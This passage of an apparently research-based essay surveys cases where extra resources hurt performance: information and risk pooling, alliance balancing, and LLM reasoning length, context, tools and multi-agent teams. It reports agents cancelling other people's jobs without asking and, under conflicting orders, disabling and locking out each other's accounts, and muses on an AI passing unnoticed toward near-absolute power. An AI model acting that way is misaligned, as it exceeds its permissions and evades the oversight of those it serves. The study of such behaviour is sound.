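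Information can do harm in a similar way. Suppose two farmers face equal chances of a wet year and a dry one. One harvests 200 sacks of corn in a wet year and 80 in a dry one, and the other does the reverse. Before anyone knows the weather, they can agree to pool their harvests and take 140 sacks each whatever happens. If someone announces the weather before they agree, the farmer who will harvest 200 sacks has no reason to share. So before the announcement, each farmer faces an even chance of 200 or 80 sacks instead of a certain 140.

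Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, proved a general version of this. People who dislike risk would pay an outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading. With the logarithmic preferences Hirshleifer uses in his numerical example, a farmer would value the gamble at about 126 sacks, and so would give up as many as 13 to stop the announcement. Genetic testing raises the same problem, since people can't insure against a disease once everybody knows who is going to get it.

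This is consistent with Good's theorem about free information, which applies when an agent can choose from the same set of acts whatever it learns. Here, the announcement takes away the farmers' chance to pool. A farmer would gain nothing by covering his ears, because his neighbour would still have heard.

A forecast helps a farmer if only he has it and nobody else suspects that he does. He can pool when he expects a bad year and decline when he expects a good one, which gives him 170 sacks on average. The extra 30 come from his neighbour, who averages 110. But if the neighbour finds out about the forecast, he will take an offer to pool as a sign that the farmer's harvest will be poor, and refuse. The farmer then loses the chance to share risk, even though he never told anyone what was forecast.

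Hirshleifer's result also depends on when the news arrives and what people can do with it. An announcement after the farmers have agreed to pool does no harm. An early one could help if it let them plant a crop suited to the weather and the larger harvest outweighed the added risk. *The Two Faces of Information* models both effects together and finds conditions under which public information is undesirable even though it is free and accurate.

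### How often strength provokes opposition

The best-known real example of such a response is an alliance against a powerful state. Suppose one country has a strength of 90 and its two neighbours have 60 and 50. The neighbours don't ally because they distrust each other, so the strong country is well ahead of either. If it grows to 100 and this frightens them into an alliance, it faces a combined strength of 110. Political scientists call this balancing. Christopher McCallion, writing for the think tank Defense Priorities, notes that states can also balance by building up their own forces.

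The historical record on whether great powers balance against strong states is mixed. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, report that the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers or against sea powers that threatened to dominate the wider world. Many writers have nonetheless treated balancing as close to a law. Christopher Layne, for example, describes a "seemingly ironclad rule" that dominant states always provoke other great powers into opposing and defeating them.

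In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), Levy and Thompson studied the last five centuries and found that when power in the global system was more concentrated, opposing coalitions were fewer and smaller. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. They argue that this is because sea powers mostly want access to markets, while a neighboring state with a dominant army may want territory.

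Even where a coalition forms against it, a strong state isn't necessarily worse off than if it had stayed weak. A weak state also has enemies, and they may need no allies to defeat it. The European record is good evidence that strength can provoke opposition, but we can't tell from it how often the opposition hurt a state more than its strength helped.

Competition law is a more organized response, and it too seems to begin at a threshold. According to the American Antitrust Institute (2018), virtually all the mergers that US agencies challenged in fiscal year 2003 would have left three firms or fewer, or given the merged firm at least 60% of the market. These figures are old and cover only one year. If they are typical, the law allows few of the mergers that are profitable in Cournot's model without cost savings, because those need at least 80% of the firms to join.

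When the government blocks a merger, the firm loses its legal fees and some time, but it keeps the business it started with. Being large harms a firm only if regulators stop it from doing something it could do when it was smaller. They sometimes do, for example by forbidding a dominant firm to sign exclusive contracts that its small competitors may sign.

### When the harm disappears

The merging firms can avoid their loss if the outsider doesn't know about the merger, if they can commit to their old output, or if they absorb the outsider too. The same model gives a figure for each case, assuming the three firms share the profit equally if they all merge.

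| Situation | Joint profit of the two firms |
|---|---|
| Separate | 0.125 |
| Merged, and the outsider knows | 0.111 |
| Merged, and the outsider doesn't know | 0.141 |
| Merged, and bound to produce 1/2 | 0.125 |
| Merged with the outsider as well | 0.167 |

Secrecy would also help Ann. If Cal wrongly believed that Ben was the better shot, he would aim at Ben, and Ann's chance of survival would rise from 29.0% to 43.5%, which is higher than at any hit rate in the earlier table. But a strength is hard to hide once an agent starts using it, and others won't give way to a strength they don't know about.

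Restraint has to be visible, so an agent can't easily combine it with secrecy. But a credible commitment can do more than undo the harm, and it need not be a commitment to restraint. Dunaway shows that if two of four firms merge and can commit to an output before the others choose, their joint profit rises from 0.080 to 0.083, while each outsider's falls from 0.040 to 0.028. The merged firms commit to producing more than they did before, and this helps them because the outsiders believe it.

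Layne reports that supporters of American dominance argue that a large enough lead removes the harm, because other states can't realistically hope to match the United States and have no reason to try, since its dominance is benevolent. Levy and Thompson's finding about concentrated power fits both parts of this argument, because the leading sea powers were far ahead and also relatively uninterested in their neighbours' land. We can't easily tell which of the two kept the coalitions small.

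An agent heading for such a lead may have to pass through a stage when it is strong enough to alarm others but still weak enough for them to stop. European land powers met the most resistance as they neared dominance, and Ann's chances fall sharply when she overtakes Ben. An agent that foresaw this might stop short of the dangerous stage, as a firm might decide not to merge. It might also try to get through the stage quickly or unnoticed, which matters for any AI system with a chance at near-absolute power. Better reasoning could help an agent choose between these courses, but it would not remove the danger, because the other side's response is rational too.

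## What happens when one AI model gets more thinking time, text or tools

A language model answering a question on its own can do worse when it has more time to think, more text to read or more tools to choose from, even though it has no rivals to provoke or staff to supervise. Researchers can measure this more directly than in firms or countries, because they can give the same model the same question twice and change only the resource.

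### More time to think

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers measure its length in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write.

Longer reasoning usually helps. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks, with roughly ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens. Scores rose substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity and expert-level mathematics, and newer models scored higher at large token budgets. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports no sign of a plateau in performance when GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 used far more computation to write code that a computer could verify.

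These tests partly protected the models from changing right answers to wrong ones. In one of McFadyen and colleagues' set-ups, the model was told whether each answer was right and stopped at the first right one. Most questions people ask a model don't come with such a check.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, they told a model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. They also set a number of tokens for each model and told it to use them all. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the irrelevant material was computer code, it fell to about 80%. With longer reasoning, the accuracy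 of OpenAI's o3 held steady on the probability version and improved on the code version.

Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, but when Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing the models examples of other students with their real grades removed the effect in every model except o3-mini.

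Gema and colleagues also let the models choose how long to reason, took five answers to each question and compared the short answers with the long ones. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1 got about 70% of its shortest answers right and 30% of its longest. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning does harm, because a model that starts badly may reason for longer as it tries to recover, as *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes. The results on logic puzzles fit that explanation: all nine models were less accurate in their longer answers when they chose the length, but four of them became more accurate when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

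Bad starts can't explain the accuracy Claude Opus 4 lost in tests where the researchers set the budget. The model might have avoided those losses by stopping early, so Gema and colleagues also told models that they didn't have to use the whole budget. The Claude models still lost accuracy on the counting task because they did not stop at the right time.

Gema and colleagues had to construct special tasks to find this. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned.

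### Knowing when to stop

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut off models' reasoning at many points and made them answer at each one, to find when they should have stopped. Models that reason about images often reached the right answer early and then switched to a wrong one. Stopping each time at the first right answer would have raised accuracy by up to 21%, but doing so requires the answer key. Practical early-stopping methods shortened the reasoning but did not prevent these losses.

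Such losses can look larger than they are in hindsight, because a model may have reached the right answer only by luck before losing it. A model that guessed at random each time among four options, at ten different points, would be right at least once 94% of the time, but its last guess would be right only 25% of the time. If guessing explained all the losses, we would expect more of them on multiple-choice questions than on open ones, where lucky guesses are rarer. Caldarella and colleagues instead found losses on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of open ones.

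Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, reduced the role of luck by taking 16 answers at each stopping point. Across six models, full reasoning was 9 percentage points less accurate than the best stopping point. Within each family, larger models lost less:

| Model family | Size, in billions of parameters | Loss from reasoning past the best point |
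|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Thinking | 4 | 9.1 points |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 30 | 5.6 points |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 7 | 13.4 points |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 14 | 9.5 points |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 32 | 8.9 points |

Accuracy measured from 16 answers still depends partly on luck. If a model had a steady 50% chance of being right, and researchers took 16 answers at each of about 30 points, the best point would typically show an accuracy of about 75%. Stronger models answer more consistently, so they have fewer peaks caused by luck, which could account for part of the improvement with size.

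Training also affects how long a model benefits from extra reasoning. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that R1-32B kept gaining from it for longer than s1-32B, a model of the same size. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that a model's training determines how long it can reason coherently.

The six models Guan and colleagues studied all date from 2025, so the results don't show whether the best models of 2026 still overthink. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide to the setting that controls how much work the company's models put into a response, warns that the highest setting can lead Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, to overthink some simpler tasks. For the newer Claude Fable 5.2, the guide describes gains above the default setting as uneven and often small at the top, but doesn't warn that accuracy falls.

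The software vendor Latitude checked a claim that Claude Opus 5 does best at a middle thinking setting. On 13 tasks where the agent could not check its own work, it solved none at the lowest setting and eight at the highest, although the tester had publicly predicted a peak in the middle. On 18 tasks where it could check, it solved all of them at every setting. The samples are small, but the results suggest that extra thinking still often helps a strong model on hard problems. They don't show what would happen on trick questions like the one about fruit.

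### More text

A longer input can contain more useful facts, but it can also make each fact harder to use. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the difficulty of finding a fact from the difficulty of using it. They put the facts at the beginning of the input and the question at the end, with up to about 30,000 tokens of irrelevant essays in between. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, could copy out the facts and question perfectly for 970 of 1,000 problems from a general knowledge test, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24%.

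The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and in another test they masked the filler completely, so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question. The masked filler had no content to distract the model, but it still put a gap between the facts and the question. Accuracy fell anyway:

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
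|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list | 97% | 47% | 66% | 32% |
| School mathematics | 86% | 67% | 65% | 49% |
| General knowledge | 63% | 42% | 54% | 42% |
| Writing code | 57% | 7% | 35% | 27% |

Free disposal fails here in an unusual way, because the models lost accuracy even when the researchers kept them from reading the irrelevant text. Du and colleagues suspect that models pick up a position bias in training. Moving the facts next to the question did not solve the problem, since 30,000 blank spaces before both still lowered accuracy by up to 20 points.

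Larger commercial models did better. With 30,000 blank spaces in the middle, Llama lost 48 points on the addition task, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every answer right. On school mathematics, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini 2.0 gained 6. The experiment is evidence that the loss can shrink, but these models are now old, so it is weaker evidence of how much loss remains in 2026.

Du and colleagues recovered much of the loss by asking the model to copy out the relevant facts, then giving it a new, short prompt containing only those facts and the question. When the original prompt included about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 36% to 67%, close to the 71% it scored without filler. GPT-4o improved by up to 4 points on a separate test with long documents. The method depends on the model finding the right facts, which were mostly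 easy to find in these experiments.

In ordinary use, a search system usually decides what the model reads. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) compares giving a model 10 documents and 100. The 100 documents almost always included a relevant one, but the model's accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points. By Good's theorem, the extra documents could not make an ideal agent do worse on average.

Developers can also keep surplus text away from the model. Suppose a manager asks an AI agent which employees went over their travel budgets. The agent could read more than 2,000 expense items and add them up itself, or it could write a short program that does this and returns only a few names. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that using programs this way cut token use on complex research tasks by 37%. Accuracy on an internal test of finding information rose only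 from 25.6% to 28.5%, and some of that gain probably came from having a program do the processing rather than from the shorter input.

Anthropic still saw a use for such filters in 2026, when it released a feature it promoted in *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*. This suggests that surplus text was still at least a practical problem for newer models, if only because it costs money to process.

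### More tools

Each tool lets a model do more but also gives it another description to read. In one example from Anthropic, the descriptions of 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens before a conversation begins. A longer list also makes mistakes more likely. The most common are choosing the wrong tool and giving it the wrong inputs, especially when two tools have similar names, such as one that notifies a user and one that notifies a channel. This resembles the noisy-choice model, in which each extra option has a small chance of looking better than the right one.

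Several research teams have found that models perform worse when given longer lists of tools. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) describes two studies in which models called tools less accurately as the list grew or as researchers added similar tools. In a third study it describes, performance clearly fell as the number of tools rose from one to 11,100. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), several models completed fewer tasks as the number of irrelevant tools increased.

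GitHub dealt with this by shortening Copilot's default list, but an agent can also keep its tools out of sight until it needs them. In November 2025, Anthropic introduced a search tool for this purpose. The model begins with only the search tool and perhaps a few others it often uses, and loads the descriptions of three to five relevant tools when a task calls for them. The company tested two generations of its models with large collections of tools:

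| Model | Accuracy with every tool listed | Accuracy with tool search | Loss from the full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 49% | 74% | 25 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 88.1% | 8.6 points |

With the full list of tools, the newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, lost about a third as many points as Claude Opus 4, and it still did better than the older model did with search. But it also made fewer mistakes in general. The full list nearly doubled Opus 4's failure rate, from 26% to 51%, and raised Opus 4.5's by 72%, from 11.9% to 20.5%. Judged by the proportional increase in failures, the newer model was only somewhat better at coping with extra tools. These are a company's own tests of a feature it sells, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

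Anthropic's software for building agents now uses tool search by default. According to the company's current documentation, models start choosing tools less accurately once 30 to 50 are loaded. With search, an agent can draw on up to 10,000 tools, and each search loads at most five by default. This largely restores free disposal, since a tool that is never loaded can't interfere with the model's choice. But searching adds a step, so loading all the tools at the start is usually faster when there are fewer than about ten.

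The search can also go wrong. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports that expanding a library from 100 tools to 500 sometimes lowered accuracy, particularly when the system matched each question directly to a tool. A larger library contains more tools that resemble the right one, and the search may return two versions of the same calculator with slightly different assumptions. A search also filters poorly if it returns too many tools. If four of 58 tools suit a task, 20 picked at random will include at least one of them 83% of the time.

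A model may also use a tool when it would do better without one. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 scored 11% lower in one comparison when it could use tools than when it could not. On simple problems, using tools reduced the performance of Meta's Llama models by 49%. The leading commercial models used tools least often, which suggests that stronger models are better at avoiding unnecessary tool use. But models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers used tools more than other open models, so training that improves a model's problem-solving may also make it overuse tools. Searching for relevant tools would not prevent overuse, because a calculator is relevant even to a sum the model could do without it.

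## When adding AI agents to a team lowers its performance

A company can give a difficult job to several AI agents instead of one. Each is usually a copy of a language model with its own instructions, tools and record of what it has read and done. The agents can work on different parts of the job at the same time, but they don't share a memory, so each has to send messages or leave files to tell the others what it has learned.

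Adding agents to a team may make the job more expensive, improve the result by less with each added agent, or make the result worse, which is the only one of the three that is a net harm.

### Dividing one budget among several agents

A team usually uses more computation than a single agent, so when it does better, the extra computation may be the reason. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) removed this difference by giving single agents and teams the same total computation. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than 2025. Each attempt used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens, regardless of the number of agents.

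They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents worked separately, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. Centralized teams had an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks and checks the results. Decentralized teams debated until they agreed, and hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some direct contact between members. The table shows how often three of these five arrangements succeeded.

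| Task | One agent | Centralized team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Software engineering | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Planning in a game | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Team performance ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent's on financial analysis to 70.0% worse on planning. Averaged over every task and kind of team, teams did 0.3% worse. The software and command-line figures are rough, because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 of those tasks.

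Financial analysis divides easily, because one agent can read news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. But in the Minecraft planning tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory, which everyone could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Only the third agent was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up tokens.

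Hybrid teams took 44 turns on average, compared with seven for a single agent. With a total budget of 4,800 tokens, the team had about 110 tokens per turn and the single agent had about 670. So the experiment measures the effect of dividing a fixed budget among more agents and doesn't show what a larger budget would do. Four agents with 4,800 tokens each might well beat one agent with 4,800. The 70% loss also comes from choosing the wrong kind of team, since the owner of the budget could still have run one agent.

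### The 45% threshold and the error figures

Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents tend to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The threshold comes from a statistical model in which the effect of having more agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is how far the single agent's success rate lies above the average, in standard deviations. The effect falls to zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

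The exact figure is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true value could easily be zero or negative. The second number was no longer statistically significant after Kim and colleagues corrected for testing many relationships at once, and they now call it a directional pattern. The rule matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software engineering and command-line work. But decentralized teams raised the success rate on office tasks from 63%, already well above the threshold, to 66%. Centralized teams also did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, where the single agent scored well below the threshold.

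Some saturation is unavoidable because no team can succeed more than 100% of the time. A perfect team would do only 11% better than an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, but nearly three times as well as one that succeeds 35% of the time. This limits how much a team can gain, but it can't explain why some teams did worse than one agent.

According to the same study, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The rate of failed tasks rose only by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3, and it couldn't have doubled, because a single agent already failed more than half the time. The larger figures also didn't significantly predict performance by themselves once the model accounted for other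 features of the teams.

### What extra agents cost and when they stop helping

In ordinary use, the budget usually grows with the team. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of one to 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. Total token use rose with team size. The average per agent fell until teams reached six to eight agents, then rose.

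Wu and colleagues call a team size optimal when it has the lowest average token use per agent, but someone who wants an online shop pays for the total tokens used. In an invented example, one agent uses 100,000 tokens to build the shop, while eight agents use 50,000 each. The bill for eight agents is four times as large, even though the average is half. Eight agents might still be worth paying for if they built a better shop or finished sooner, but token counts don't measure quality or speed.

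Extra agents may also add less than their number suggests because they tend to give the same answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, named their account after the French engineer Max Ringelmann, who found that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard than they do alone. They measure the effective size of a team of N agents as

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ),

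where ρ is the correlation between the agents' answers. It is zero if the agents answer independently and one if they always agree.

| Correlation | Effective size of 5 agents | Effective size of 30 agents | Most that any team can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 30.0 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.85 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the correlation stays the same as agents join, the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ. The team can keep growing in effect only if the correlation falls as it gets larger. To allow for this, Bertalanič and Fortuna use the formula

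ρ = c/N^β.

A β of zero gives the fixed ceiling in the table, and any β above zero removes it.

They tested this mainly with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. Up to 30 copies answered each question alone, then revised their answers twice after seeing what the others had said. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the effective size levelled off at about 1.2. On arithmetic word problems, 30 debating agents had an effective size of about 1.8, compared with about six when agents revised their answers without seeing one another's. Agents that rechecked their own work became up to 18 percentage points more accurate, and debating agents scored within three points of them. Of the remedies they tried, only mixing different models raised the ceiling.

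This is evidence that returns flatten, which is a weaker claim than that adding agents does harm. The measure also tracks variety, so 30 agents that all give the right answer count as one. On questions the model can already answer, a low effective size means only that the extra copies wasted money.

### When a larger team gives worse answers

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for the point where adding agents starts to lower performance. One to eight copies of a model spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the first agent then wrote the answer. The budget grew with the team, with token use rising roughly with the square of the number of agents. Small models mostly performed worse as the team grew. With models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy often rose to a peak and then fell.

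A longer discussion also gives each agent more to read, which can lower accuracy even when the extra text is blank. To control for this, Li and colleagues padded the discussions with neutral filler to the same length. The curve still appeared after this change. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5 72B got 61% right with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. This suggests that the discussion itself caused part of the drop, but the samples are small. Each subject had 17 questions, which the team answered three times, so the drop from four agents to eight was four answers out of 51. The drop was larger in logical reasoning, where Llama 3.1 70B scored 27 percentage points lower with eight agents than with one.

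The best team size may differ between models. Kim and colleagues tried teams of one to nine agents and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at a smaller size.

Teams have more trouble when no agent has all the information. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided data among two to 100 agents, which had to exchange messages or files until they all knew the answer. Some tasks were easy to split, such as finding the largest number, because each agent could report the largest number in its own share. Others, such as sorting all the numbers, could require any agent to hear from any other. The study compared each team with a single agent that received all the data. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the success rate of two-agent teams was 15% to 49% lower than the single agent's. On the two harder kinds of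 task, the success rate of 50-agent teams was 80% to 100% lower.

The agents often had most of the information they needed. On the easiest kind of task, 88% of the answers from DeepSeek-V3.1 agents were close to correct, but only 62% were exactly right. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents are better at collecting information than at combining it.

However, the amount of data grew with the team, so 50 agents had 25 times as much data as two. The results are good evidence that agents struggle to combine scattered information, but they don't show how adding agents would affect performance on a job that stayed the same size.

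### Whether more capable models lose less

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, compared one agent with two on tasks of the same size. They used 32 puzzles that a single agent could usually solve if it saw everything, then split each puzzle between two copies of the same model. In one puzzle, each agent saw about half the cells of a maze, and the two had to agree on a route. The collaboration tax is the single agent's score minus the pair's.

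Across 11 models, the loss from working in pairs shrank steadily as capability rose. The weakest models lost about half of their score, and even the strongest lost some. A single agent that received both partial views and had to combine them kept 93% to 99% of its full score, so combining the views was not the main difficulty.

Pairs failed because agents stated things that neither had seen, didn't ask for facts they lacked, didn't write down their combined information, or accepted a partner's answer without checking it. In one maze, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped rows and columns when it listed the walls. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the list, so the two agreed on a route around walls that weren't there. Adding an instruction against each habit recovered about 38% of the loss, and the conversations took fewer turns.

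A weak partner also lowered performance less than we might expect. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.87 out of 1, two copies of the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.35, and one of each averaged 0.73. The mixed pair scored closer to the stronger pair, but replacing one of two Sonnet copies with nano would still lower the average score.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test that shows the same trend. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favored the worse option, but individual agents also held private facts that should have led the group to choose the better one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was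 nearly always right.

But a model can be good at a task and still bad at doing it with others. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in teams in a survival game, where some goals needed only one agent and others needed several to act together. At the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 had the second-highest score on single-agent goals, with 11.8% of the available reward, but earned only 4.2% on joint goals. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% on single-agent goals and 17.5% on joint ones. Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller open model, also coordinated better than GPT-5.4. Being able to send messages helped coordination more than memory or longer reasoning.

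On this evidence, agents lose less performance from pooling information as models improve, although the loss can differ greatly between two equally capable models. The evidence from pairs doesn't establish what happens in large teams, and Sun and colleagues note that their puzzles are unlike the work companies give agents.

### Hundreds of agents on one project

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried to run many coding agents on one project. At first the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. An agent had to lock the file while using it, so that no other agent could take the same task. Agents held the locks for too long or forgot to release them, and 20 agents got through about as much work as two or three. By Amdahl's law, 20 agents would work only two to three times as fast as one if 30% to 47% of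 the work had to run in sequence.

Cursor then removed the locks and made an agent's edit fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. The agents no longer had to wait, but none of them took on difficult tasks, and they made small, safe changes instead.

The arrangement that worked divided the agents into planners and workers. Planners studied the code, created tasks, and could appoint other planners for particular areas. Workers completed one task at a time without talking to each other. After each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue. With hundreds of workers, the system wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Cursor also tried adding an agent to check quality and resolve conflicts, but this agent delayed the workers, who could already handle conflicts themselves.

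This is a company's account of its own system. It includes no comparison with a single agent, and the number of lines of code is a poor measure of a browser's quality. It is still strong evidence that team size alone doesn't determine the outcome, since 20 agents in one arrangement mostly waited while hundreds in another kept working.

Some jobs need little coordination. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. For comparison, it assigned separate agents to particular parts of the same code. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, and the separate agents found 21 with 6.5 million, or about three per million. About half of the flaws the group found were in code that the separate agents had not been assigned to search. When Anthropic counted only the places that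 both had searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. The group was still finding flaws at a steady rate when the test ended.

If one of these agents missed a flaw, the others could still carry on. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, where each agent's code had to work with everyone else's. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the proposed changes made it into the game, and that share fell most steeply for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, those two models proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

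All the games were bad, regardless of group size, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. The share of accepted changes measures how much work the agents wasted, not how good the game was. A group of 80 with a low share might still have added more to the game than a group of ten.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) attributes OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, to a large number of agents working together. This result shows that a large group can do valuable research, but without a smaller group for comparison, we can't tell how many of the agents were needed.

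### Copies that make the same choice

A group of people usually has some variety, but copies of one model tend to act alike in the same situation. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. Each agent checked the system up to 30 times a second to try to get its own jobs through. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

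A group can also waste a shared resource when all its members make the same choice about it. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete eight jobs if they divided their requests well. The experimenters gave each agent a number, which was different for every agent in some groups and the same for all nine in others. Both sets of groups received the same numbers overall, so only the arrangement differed.

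With the model Sol, groups of nine agents completed an average of 7.25 jobs when each agent had a different number, 5.12 when all had the same number, and 6.00 when they had none. Gemini also averaged 7.25 with different numbers, compared with 5.50 and 5.04 in the other two conditions. The assigned numbers carried no information about the jobs, but they gave otherwise identical agents a reason to act differently. They didn't help Haiku, which chose the same option every time.

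### Agents that work for different people

So far, all the agents in a team have had the same goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues compared teams in which each person had their own agent with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. In one of their four settings, four to 16 researchers shared a supply of tokens that was too small for all their jobs, so someone had to decide which jobs mattered most. The table shows how much of the best possible result each arrangement achieved.

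| Model | Coordinator | Separate agents that can talk | Separate agents that can't talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Many of the agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16, and the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so team size may not explain the whole drop. GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher, though the people whose jobs were cancelled may not have benefited.

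Being able to talk helped greatly in that setting, but it could also hurt. In a simulated clinic, each patient's agent tried to get an urgent appointment in a full calendar. Teams of Opus 5 agents met the patients' needs 81.0% of the time when they couldn't message one another and 69.5% when they could. The agents could already share information through patients' notes, so messages added less, and their net effect was a loss of 11.5 percentage points.

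The remedies depended on the setting. For the shared tokens, Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader with no jobs of its own. Every version of the leader improved the result at every team size. When the leader was also told to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight people did better than the coordinator.

In the clinic, the team needed firmer instructions. The agents often knew that a patient was urgent but offered a later date or a place on a waiting list. The researchers told them to book urgent patients for the same day, act on news from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. With Opus 5, the team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. The coordinator didn't have these instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that separate agents are better. But most of the team's failures were evidently avoidable.

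Conflicting orders caused more serious trouble. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Each agent soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But the more capable Mythos models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce, so capability also made them better at overpowering the others.

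### When no agent is responsible for the whole

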